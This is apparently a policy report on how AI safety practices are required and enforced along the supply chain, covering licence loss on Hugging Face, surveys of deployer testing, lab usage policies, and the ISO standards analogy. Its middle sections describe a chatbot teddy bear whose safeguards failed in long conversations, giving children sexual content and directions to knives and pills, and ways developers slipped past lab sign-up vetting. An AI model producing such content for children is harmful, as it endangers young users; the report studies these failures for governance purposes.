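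The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a child model derived from it, mostly towards looser terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, including pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. This may breach the original licence.

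Modified models' cards were also about half as long, on average, as those of the original models, and around 30% of modified models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. A short card can be good enough if it links to the original's, but fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a modified model also needs its own test results, which an automatic template is unlikely to supply.

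Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models one step further, into 136,375 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers dropped restrictive terms. They kept licences written for AI, which often restrict how people may use a model, in only 0.4% of cases. That low figure probably makes breaches look more common than they are, because a developer can usually put an application's own code under a different licence as long as the project includes the model's terms. Jewitt and colleagues also used software to read the licences, and lawyers disagree about which licences are compatible.

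Licence restrictions on how a model is used can be lost at these steps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the top 500 open-weight models have such restrictions. The share of downloads under these licences has been growing, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

The studies show that terms and documents often get lost when people modify and reuse models. They don't show how many businesses release untested models to the public, because many Hugging Face and GitHub users are students and hobbyists, and many uploaded models never reach a customer.

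### Firms that use AI

Official statistics on AI mostly count the firms that use it. American hospitals are an exception, because a government-funded survey also covers how they test it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for instance to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or miss an appointment. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

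| Practice in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Testing for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did none of this. Most of the rest didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias.

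A *Health Affairs* study found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them, MedTech Dive reported, while Chang and colleagues put the share that had evaluated them for accuracy that year at 80%. The *Health Affairs* figure may be lower because the study looked at tests on a hospital's own patients. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, calls these local tests essential because a model that works on a generic dataset may fail in a particular hospital.

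Hospitals are probably close to the best case among deployers, because they have used predictive models for decades and employ clinicians who can recognise a bad prediction. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and it did not cover chatbots.

The most detailed survey of the wider economy in this group is the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the market research firm Fifth Quadrant produced with government sponsorship. In April and May 2025, the firm surveyed decision-makers at 418 organisations with at least 20 staff that were using AI or introducing it. It asked about 45 practices, from keeping records to reviewing data for bias, and gave two points for each practice in place and one for each practice planned. The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024. Because an organisation could score 50 by planning every practice without having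 any in place, the average overstates how much organisations are already doing.

Other answers suggest that organisations overrate themselves. In the lowest-scoring group, about four in five said they had implemented AI standards or guidelines, but the group had put in place an average of only four or five of the 45 practices. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% of organisations across the survey were confident about human oversight of their AI, while 23% had fully implemented it. It reports similar gaps in testing and monitoring.

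Larger organisations were more likely to be in the top-scoring group, but there is no sign of steady improvement with size. The group included 21% of larger organisations and 9% of smaller ones, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*. The full report's breakdown implies that "larger" means at least 1,000 staff. Shares calculated from the same breakdown are about 9% for organisations with 20 to 99 staff, 7% for those with 100 to 249, and 9% for those with 250 to 999. Each of these three figures rests on roughly ten organisations, so the small differences between them mean nothing.

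A firm's sector explains less about its score than one might expect. The survey treats health, education and government as one sector, which was among the most common in both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups. The survey excludes firms with fewer than 20 staff, so it would not have included the fifteen-person software company.

### Unable or unwilling

Firms may skip safety work because they lack the knowledge and money to do it, or because they have little to gain from it. The two explanations call for different remedies, but much of the evidence would fit either one.

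Developers mostly describe a lack of knowledge and resources. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were an obstacle, 83% agreed that a shortage of staff was, and 74% agreed that a shortage of money and time was. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with the staff shortage for the highest average score. One interviewee complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Small and independent hospitals also have lower rates of testing, which fits this explanation.

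However, the survey did not let respondents blame incentives. Its list of eleven obstacles came from the interviews and included neither a lack of client demand for tests nor the chance that nobody would notice missing tests. The nearest item, the trade-off between safety and performance, had the least support, at 64%. A shortage of money can also reflect priorities. If the software company pays for a feature that pharmacies request instead of tests, which none of them request, its developers will experience this as a lack of budget.

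A lack of money does not easily explain the missing safety disclosures in the Agent Index. The index includes products from Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, which can afford to test an agent and publish the results. It found documented compliance with some standard for 25 of the 30 agents, often an information security standard of the kind corporate buyers ask about. These companies seem able to produce evidence when it helps them sell. Still, the index measures disclosure, and a company might keep good test results private for legal or competitive reasons.

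The licence data rule out cost as the reason for most conflicts more clearly than they rule out ignorance. Jewitt and colleagues found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts they identified in applications, so in most cases the developer could have fixed the problem without paying anything or giving up the model. Developers may have been unaware of the problem, or known that the terms were unlikely to be enforced. Laufer and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, suggesting that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

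In a few of the interviews, developers described taking precautions when customers or their own companies asked for them, though these accounts are only anecdotes. One developer, who builds AI products for banks, said these customers put privacy first, and masked personal details before the model received any data. Another documented decisions because the company audited them. A third stopped work whenever the legal or compliance team said no.

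To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a random group of small developers free test sets and training, then check a year later whether they were still testing. They could also compare similar firms before and after a large client began to demand results. None of the studies here did either. Hospitals are a possible place to start, because the share testing all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in one year, but Chang and colleagues don't identify the cause.

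On the present evidence, a lack of knowledge and staff plausibly explains the safety gaps at the fifteen-person software company, but weak incentives better explain those at large platforms such as HubSpot. Better guidance would therefore help the software company more than it would change HubSpot's practices.

### When the lab's safeguards are enough

Firms that use AI mainly for writing and editing can reasonably do very little about safety. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an advert will read the result before anyone else does, and the lab's refusal training and monitoring already deal with the most severe harms. A testing programme for this kind of work would cost the firm more than the mistakes it prevented.

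Gao and colleagues' sample partly supports this argument. Only 9% of the survey respondents and two of the 16 interviewees described safety-critical projects, so some of those who gave documentation a low priority may have been right to do so. Firms also seem to adjust their effort to the risk. In the Australian survey, organisations with high-risk uses had adopted safeguards at nearly twice the rate of those with low-risk uses, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy. Rules that ignored differences in risk would burden small firms most.

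The argument has two weak points. The definition of "safety-critical" is narrow and would leave out a tool that rejects job applicants unfairly or reveals someone's medical history. Gao and colleagues also classified each system by its intended purpose, but a chatbot bought to tidy up emails may be answering customers' complaints six months later. Of the incidents they studied, 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use.

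Even a firm with low-risk uses needs to know what its staff do with AI and reassess the risks when that changes. This takes some attention but little technical skill. A pharmacy needs to do much more if its customers act on an AI assistant's answers without a pharmacist reading them first.

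## What labs require of developers, and how they enforce it

A developer must accept a frontier lab's terms before using its API. The contract lets the lab require some of the safety work that developers and deployers would otherwise skip. The lab can ask what the developer plans to build, restrict certain uses, offer guidance and filters, monitor traffic, and close the developer's account if it breaks the rules. Most labs ask very little at the start and rely on catching violations later.

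### What the terms require

A usage policy is the part of a lab's contract that lists what customers may not do with its models. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, developers may not automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, employment, housing, credit, insurance and education. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The previous version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions and submissions, which matters for AI agents that place orders or file forms. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification.

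Another OpenAI rule, more relevant to the pharmacy, bars developers from offering tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A customer who asks about taking ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets is clearly asking for tailored advice, though whether answering requires a licence depends on local law. The pharmacy employs licensed pharmacists, but OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a pharmacist approves every answer, reads a sample each week, or checked the leaflets once before launch. The software company has a reason to prefer the last reading, because it takes the least pharmacist time.

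OpenAI's policy has no general requirement to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, although it bans impersonation and any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials. It also doesn't require developers to test a product before launch. It prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its limits on training other models. This wording leaves it unclear whether a developer may send its own fine-tuned assistant a few hundred harmful requests to see whether the assistant still refuses them. OpenAI probably doesn't want to punish such a test, and it could easily clarify this.

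The labs differ most on products for children. The table draws on OpenAI's policy and on NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, from March 2026.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Other firms' products for children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed if the developer does not expose minors to age-inappropriate content |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with age-appropriate safeguards and a notice that the product uses AI |
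| Google | 13 | Banned if the service targets under-18s or they are likely to use it |
| xAI | 13 | No matching age limit in the terms for business customers |

Only Google's rule is simple to apply, because a reviewer can tell from the packaging that a talking toy rabbit is for children. Applying OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would require testing how well the developer's safeguards work.

These duties bind whoever holds the account, in this case the software company. The pharmacy bought its assistant from that company and has no contract with the lab, so it may never have seen the usage policy. Yet the pharmacists who would review the answers work for the pharmacy. The software company can therefore keep its promise to the lab only if it writes the same duty into its contract with the pharmacy and checks that the pharmacy complies.

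Much of what the labs offer beyond these rules is voluntary, including OpenAI's free moderation filter. In March 2026 OpenAI also released ready-made instructions for protecting teenagers, covering graphic violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI intends them as a starting point, and they do not include the full extent of its internal policies. They are also meant for teenagers, while some toy makers sell to parents of three-year-olds.

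### FoloToy's bear

The best-documented test of these rules began with Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the toy maker FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a web page. The American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund bought Kumma and three other toys with AI chatbots for its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published that November. One of the other toys never held an internet connection long enough to be tested.

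Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it tended to give some information and then change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, its safeguards failed. It described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students.

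FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was running a model from the French company Mistral when it gave step-by-step directions for lighting a match, though news reports often blame OpenAI's model. OpenAI's classifiers would not normally check a conversation with another company's model, and closing FoloToy's OpenAI account would not, by itself, have stopped the bear from giving those directions.

Murray and colleagues did not measure how often a child would hear any of this. The researchers raised the sexual topics themselves, kept pressing in some conversations, and accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions. Two other toys in the test, Curio's Grok rocket and the Miko 3 robot, refused most of the dangerous questions. The toy makers' own safeguards probably explain part of the difference, but the researchers could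 not establish which models these two toys used. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data.

Before publication, PIRG asked OpenAI why other companies could put its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, which requires developers to keep minors safe, and said it provides detection tools and monitors activity. It also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use its models, which is hard to reconcile with their use in toys for small children. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use the detection tools.

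Within about a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Its spokesperson said the rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that the company monitors and enforces them, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it. Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the problem.

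FoloToy paused sales of its AI toys and later resumed them. A year later, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys, and this time FoloToy's Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension may have helped, but FoloToy had also lost sales and received much bad publicity, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Publicity alone did not fix Alilo's AI bunny, which gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, even though its maker had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test. A newcomer, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to look for knives.

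Like PIRG, Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, found such failures in AI toys. It judged 27% of the outputs in its own tests unsuitable for children, despite the toy makers' safeguards.

Alilo's bunny raises a different enforcement problem. Alilo advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. But OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (December 2025). Either the advertisement was wrong or the bunny reached the model through someone else's account. If it used someone else's account, OpenAI would have to find that account before suspending it, and the suspension might also cut off unrelated products.

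Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. This should make some resellers easier to trace. But a company does not need approval merely because its application uses a model for its features. The pharmacy's software supplier would not need it, and it seems that a firm selling finished chatbots to toy makers would not either.

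### Signing up

OpenAI used to check developers' plans in advance. According to the changelog in its usage policy, it had detailed requirements for particular types of application in 2021 and a formal "App Review" in 2022. In October 2022 it let developers who had submitted an application go ahead without waiting for approval. Two weeks later, in November, it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would instead look for violations using automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, and the number of developers has grown greatly since.

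After the FoloToy case, PIRG tested how AI companies vet developers at sign-up and published the results in March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. Its researchers applied for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and most companies required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Anthropic asked how the researchers would use its models and whether their product was for minors.

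The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, which NBC News identifies as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. Each took under 15 minutes. So Google, which bans products for children, asked nothing that would have revealed one. Anthropic did ask a question that would reveal a children's product, and still gave access. This was consistent with its terms, which allow children's products with suitable safeguards, but no one checked whether the simulated bear had any.

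NBC News also found that developers can get around Anthropic's question by signing up as "individuals". Organisations must agree to extra guidelines before they offer a product to minors, but individuals never see them. A hobbyist building a toy bear that tells bedtime stories might sign up as an individual without meaning to avoid the guidelines.

PIRG did not sell its imitation bear or run it for months with real children. The test therefore shows that the labs' initial checks were weak, but not whether the labs would have noticed the product later. In reply, OpenAI repeated that its rules bind every developer and said it runs classifiers to help protect minors.

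The toys already on sale are better evidence about later checks. PIRG found more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's. Some of these claims are doubtful, because a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems. Still, Google could have searched online shops for its model's name and asked the five sellers about it. Murray and colleagues had also noted a customer story on Google's own site that seems to imply that Miko uses Gemini to help keep its children's robots safe. Google may have made an exception to its ban for Miko, or other terms may cover that service.

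FoloToy's suspension is equally hard to verify from outside. In March 2026 the company still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore writes that the claim may have been false, or that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sign-up process that PIRG tested would not have made it difficult to open a second account.

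### What monitoring can see

*Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that people review some of what is flagged. The document is mainly about child sexual abuse material, for which OpenAI also uses detection software from the charity Thorn and lists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Such material is unacceptable in any product, so a lab can block it without knowing anything about the developer.

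Most of Kumma's conversations were different, because whether they were harmful depended on who was listening. An adult may reasonably ask a chatbot about sexual preferences, but the same answer from a teddy bear is harmful because the listener may be six years old. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot detect this. One that also reads the developer's hidden instructions might, if they mention a friendly bear and small children. A registered description of the product would be more reliable, but OpenAI stopped requiring registration in 2022. By replacing advance checks with monitoring, it also lost information that would have made the monitoring more effective.

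The same gap affects the pharmacy. The monitor may lack information about which medicine the customer has or what else they take, and the lab would need a pharmacist to spot a wrong dose.

A lab that fine-tunes a model on a developer's behalf can also screen the training file. Screening can catch a developer who openly trains a model to write malware, but it would not flag the software company's 2,000 answers from pharmacists. The lab could learn more by testing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, and it could send the developer both results. It already has the tests and the staff to interpret them, while the software company may have neither.

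### Access by application

Labs do vet customers carefully when a model could help with severe harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

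A security team looking for holes in its own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the team as well, and a looser one will let both through. By checking who is asking, Anthropic can keep the strict filter for the public without blocking legitimate defenders.

OpenAI handles exceptions to its usage policy similarly. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. Any approval applies only to that partner and that use. National security and law enforcement customers also need OpenAI's review and approval.

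In each of these cases, the customer has to identify itself because it wants something the standard service does not allow. A toy maker or a pharmacy's supplier needs only the standard service, so nobody asks it anything. A lab could do the same for ordinary products by giving new accounts its strictest content filters and loosening them once the developer has described the product and its users. A toy maker that said nothing would then at least start with strict filters. Many products for adults would also start with filters they don't need, and their developers would complain.

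One problem with selection by application is favouritism. When the American government restricted access to the labs' newest models in June 2026, more than 100 American organisations regained access to the earlier Mythos 5, while OpenAI could offer its new model to only 20 companies. The trade site DesignRush reported that nobody had explained either number. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". A small firm could make the same complaint about a lab that favours well-known applicants.

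### Models that anyone can download

With an open-weight model, the lab has no account to close and no traffic to monitor, so it has only the licence to enforce. Under Apache 2.0 or MIT, a toy maker could sell an unsafe teddy bear that runs the model without breaching the licence. A licence with use restrictions, such as Google's for Gemma, gives the lab grounds to object if the toy maker breaks them.

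Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. The lab must first learn that a product contains its model, which the product's maker need not disclose. It must then prove a breach and take legal action, possibly in another country, while the copy of the model continues to work. Some later users may not know that restrictions exist, since the terms often get lost on Hugging Face and GitHub.

Open-weight models also limit how strict a lab can be with its paying customers, because customers who dislike the lab's questions may switch to one. But switching takes effort, since the fifteen-person company would have to run its own servers or rent the model from a hosting company. A host can set terms, apply filters and close accounts much as a lab can. Its control is therefore the nearest substitute for the lab's control over small developers, although it doesn't extend to a firm that runs the model itself.

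### Should labs police their customers?

The case for asking labs to do more is that they know their models' weaknesses better than any toy maker does, can act quickly, and earn money from each product. Three months before the Kumma report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Labs can cut off a developer in days, while a court case would probably take months or years. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's investigation, objects that companies that haven't released child-safe versions of their own chatbots let almost anyone build children's products on the same technology. *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (Giese, 2026) reproduces an email to supporters in which PIRG describes this as outsourcing child safety to companies the public knows nothing about.

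Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for a single short review. Suppose that a tenth of OpenAI's two million business customers build products on its models, and that a reviewer spends half an hour on each. Both figures are invented for illustration:

200,000 products × 0.5 hours = 100,000 hours

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 59 full-time reviewers. The lab would need about three if it reviewed only products for children and products that give health advice, and these made up one in twenty. Following each product closely after launch would take far more work, because developers keep changing their instructions and models. Reviews also delay honest developers.

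Privacy is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to monitoring. To catch more bad answers at the pharmacy, a lab would have to store and read more conversations about people's illnesses and medicines. Labs could ask developers for more information at sign-up, such as what a product does and who will use it, without reading any more conversations.

The labs also compete with some of the firms they would police. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, notes that ChatGPT combines an application with an underlying model, and that OpenAI sells access to such models to makers of other applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want to bar model providers from unjustly discriminating against competitors in price, speed or quality of service. A lab that required a full description of every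 product before launch would see its rivals' plans early, and it could use a vague safety rule as a pretext to slow them down.

This is a good argument against leaving the decision to a lab's discretion, but it doesn't rule out enforcement. A lab could publish its criteria, ask only for facts that bear on safety, and apply the same rules to its own applications. OpenAI already lets developers appeal when they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. A developer that competes with the lab would trust an appeal more if an outside body heard it.

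The hardest problem is that labs are far removed from the people who use the product. A lab can ask whether a pharmacist reviews the assistant's answers, but it can't easily tell whether the pharmacist reviews them or just signed a form. If labs took responsibility for such checks, deployers might also conclude that they had less to do.

Other companies, such as retailers, are sometimes closer to the product than the lab is. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed the toys were safe, Daily Voice reported. The groups had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted toys for children as young as three but elsewhere gave the age range as 16 to 18. A retailer can see that contradiction without access to the model, the account or any conversations. Amazon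 replied that it requires sellers to comply with applicable laws, and eBay gave a similar answer. Neither publicly agreed to suspend sales.

Labs are best placed to enforce a few things they can check easily: who the developer is, what the product does, whether children will use it and whether a suitable filter is running. A dishonest developer could lie about the first three. But FoloToy sold a teddy bear under its own name with GPT-4o as the default model, so OpenAI could probably have caught it by asking a question at sign-up and then briefly testing the bear.

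## How buyers spread management standards to their suppliers

A client who buys an AI product is closer to it than the lab that trained the model, and can refuse to pay for it. Buyers in manufacturing have used this power for decades. They helped spread two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 9000 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. *Management Systems Standards* (Castka and Corbett, 2013), a review of more than 200 empirical studies, reports that more than 1.1 million organisations had adopted ISO 9000 and over 280,000 had adopted ISO 14001 by December 2012. But when the three big American car makers told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001 by 2003, only about a quarter of the industry's North American suppliers had done so by the deadline.

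### What certification involves

Both are management system standards, which cover how an organisation runs a process and set no requirements for its product. Under ISO 9000, a maker of brake parts has to write down how it reviews contracts, controls designs, buys materials, runs production and inspects the results. It must also collect these procedures in a quality manual and follow them. ISO 14001 applies the same approach to pollution. A firm adopts an environmental policy, sets its own targets, carries out a programme to meet them, measures the results and corrects what goes wrong. It must commit to obeying environmental law and to continual improvement, but the standard itself sets no emission limits.

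A firm hires an outside certifier, because ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. The certifier may be a private testing company, an accounting firm, a trade group or a government laboratory. Its auditors read the firm's documents and check that staff follow them. National accreditation bodies inspect the certifiers, sometimes by taking part in an audit. Castka and Corbett point out that no single organisation makes sure all of them apply the standards consistently.

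ISO 9000 certification cost an average of $187,000 in 1996, with a range from $50,000 to several million, according to *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002). Certification took from nine months to more than two years and usually lasted three years, with regular audits during that time. *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) cites estimates for ISO 14001 certification from under $50,000 for small firms to over $200,000 for larger ones, not counting any changes the firm has to make to its operations.

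Suppliers had a reason to accept such costs. In the 1980s large manufacturers, especially car makers such as Ford and Toyota, moved from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting how their suppliers made them. Each customer sent its own auditors and asked for its own documents. With a shared standard, a supplier could go through one outside audit and show the result to all its customers.

### From Britain to China

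ISO 9000 grew out of a British standard, BS 5750, and British firms held most of the early certificates. The counts below come from Guler and colleagues.

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| Brazil | 113 | 3,712 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

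Britain's share of the world's certificates fell from 60% to 22% in five years. By December 2009 China had 257,076 certificates, about a quarter of the world total and nearly twice as many as second-placed Italy, according to Sampaio and Saraiva.

Governments drove much of the early demand for ISO 9000. It came first from energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, industries in which the state was a customer, a producer or both. European directives then required firms to register their quality systems, which made the standard hard to avoid for many businesses in Europe and for foreign firms that hoped to sell there. Private buyers also asked for certification, and in a 1991 survey of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland, more than half required certified supplies.

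The usual account is that management standards then spread through supply chains. European firms got certified first and told their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. A Brazilian maker of pump parts, for example, might have got certified to keep its German customer. Once enough exporters were certified, other Brazilian firms followed, including some that sold nothing to Europe. These firms may have been selling to the exporters, competing with them for customers at home, or copying them.

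This account is plausible, but for years the evidence for it was anecdotal. By December 2003, ISO 9000 had reached more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) set out four conditions that must all hold if supply chains contributed to that spread, and tested them with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine of those countries. Data on individual firms matter because national counts can't show whether exporters certified before their neighbours did. The results were consistent with the standard spreading partly up supply chains, from buyers to suppliers, which leaves room for the influence of governments, consultants and fashion. Castka and Corbett also warn that researchers know little about the earliest years, when decisions by a few large firms or governments can have a disproportionate effect on later adoption.

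### Buyers, professionals and rivals

Guler and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the spread of management standards, using certificate counts for 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. The causes they considered were pressure from powerful buyers and states, norms that professionals share through their training, and imitation of competitors. Trade between countries was harder to classify, because a foreign customer may demand a certificate, recommend one or just set an example.

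They measured a country's exposure to certified trading partners like this:

exposure = sum over all partners of (partner's certificates the year before) × (partner's share of the country's trade)²

A country that did all its trade with one partner holding 10,000 certificates would have an exposure of 10,000. Splitting that trade evenly between two such partners would reduce its exposure to 2 × 10,000 × 0.5² = 5,000, because squaring the trade shares gives more weight to a dominant partner. The results were similar without the squaring, so they provide little evidence about whether dominance itself matters.

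The table uses the full model's coefficients to show the effect of a 10% rise in each measure. The measures have different scales, so only large differences between the effects mean much.

| Source of pressure | Measure | Change in certificates | Alternative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Government consumption as a share of GDP | +4.5% | Significant in two of three |
| Foreign multinationals | Stock of foreign investment as a share of GDP | +3.6% | Significant in all three |
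| Trading partners | Exposure, as defined above | +7.1% | Significant in all three |
| Rivals | Certificates in countries that trade in the same products | +1.4% | Significant in two of three |
| Professional knowledge | Technical articles per head | No significant effect | Significant in two |

The evidence for multinationals and trading partners is therefore the strongest. The weak result for professional knowledge is only weak evidence against training and guidance, because articles in scientific journals are a crude measure of what production managers know. The main model also removes all stable differences between countries, which probably include most differences in technical skill.

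Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, come closer to measuring buyers' demands by looking at where countries' exports went. In their data on 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, countries that exported more to the European Union and Japan had more ISO 9000 certificates, as did those with more involvement by multinationals. Certified firms, especially large ones, routinely required their suppliers by contract to be certified too. Neumayer and Perkins also argue that Guler and colleagues gave too little weight to business motives, because managers are more receptive to pressure from buyers when certification looks profitable.

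### Early and late adopters

Buyers seem to have mattered less for the spread of the environmental standard, ISO 14000, than for ISO 9000. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) compared possible links between 56 countries over nine years. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while ISO 14000 spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries. This may be because a faulty part can stop a buyer's production line, while a supplier's waste water affects only the area around the supplier.

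Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011), in *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, partly disagree. They found that trade also helped spread ISO 14001 in 139 countries between 1996 and 2006. Their model did not measure cultural similarity, so some of the effect they attributed to trade may have come from cultural similarity.

The study's main contribution is to separate early adoption from late, with the line drawn at 2000, by which time half the members of the United Nations had at least one certified site. In the early years, certificates were more common in countries whose governments were committed to environmental protection, where more international campaign groups were active, and where firms already used the European Union's environmental scheme. These effects later shrank or disappeared, while certified neighbours, competition from certified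 rivals and experience with ISO 9000 became more important.

A new standard has no track record, so a firm can't tell whether the certificate will be worth its price. A government can give firms a reason to adopt the standard by rewarding those that do or by threatening stricter rules. Later, consultants and auditors who already serve ISO 9000 clients can sell them ISO 14001 as well, and firms that see their competitors with a certificate start to worry about not having one.

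Lawyers slowed the early spread of ISO 14001. Countries with more environmental law firms per head had fewer certificates up to 2000, but not afterwards. An audit can uncover unknown breaches of the law, and lawyers feared that regulators would use the findings against the firm. In a survey sent to 200 American firms that had certified before 1999, 62% said uncertainty about how regulators would use audit information was an obstacle. The fear apparently faded when the expected lawsuits did not happen.

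AI developers could have the same worry. If the fifteen-person software company tests its pharmacy assistant and finds that it sometimes gives the wrong dose, an injured customer's lawyer could use the written results against the company. A cautious adviser might prefer that the company not run the test. A client's demand for results would overcome this reluctance only if the company thought the contract was worth more than the legal risk.

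### The car makers' deadline

General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced in 1999 that suppliers had to certify to ISO 14001 by 2003. A trade body, the Automotive Industry Action Group, sent suppliers a joint letter reminding them of the deadline, and its programme manager said that missing it could affect future purchasing. Ford suppliers without a certificate risked losing their "preferred" status, which would have endangered new orders without ending existing ones.

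*Greening the Supply Chain*, a revised version of Delmas and Montiel's study published in 2009, followed 3,152 plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico that sold directly to car makers. By June 2003, 861 of them (27%) had a certificate. Plants that supplied the three companies were somewhat more likely to have one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That comparison probably understates the demand's effect, because the other plants were under pressure too. Toyota gave preference to certified suppliers, Nissan was also asking for environmental management systems, and plants hoping to win Ford's business had a reason to certify. Among American plants, the certified share rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 8.5% in 2001, 20.5% in 2002 and 27.4% by June 2003. The jump just before a deadline suggests that some suppliers took it seriously, and more may have certified after the study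 ended. Still, most suppliers did not comply with an explicit request from some of the most powerful buyers in the world.

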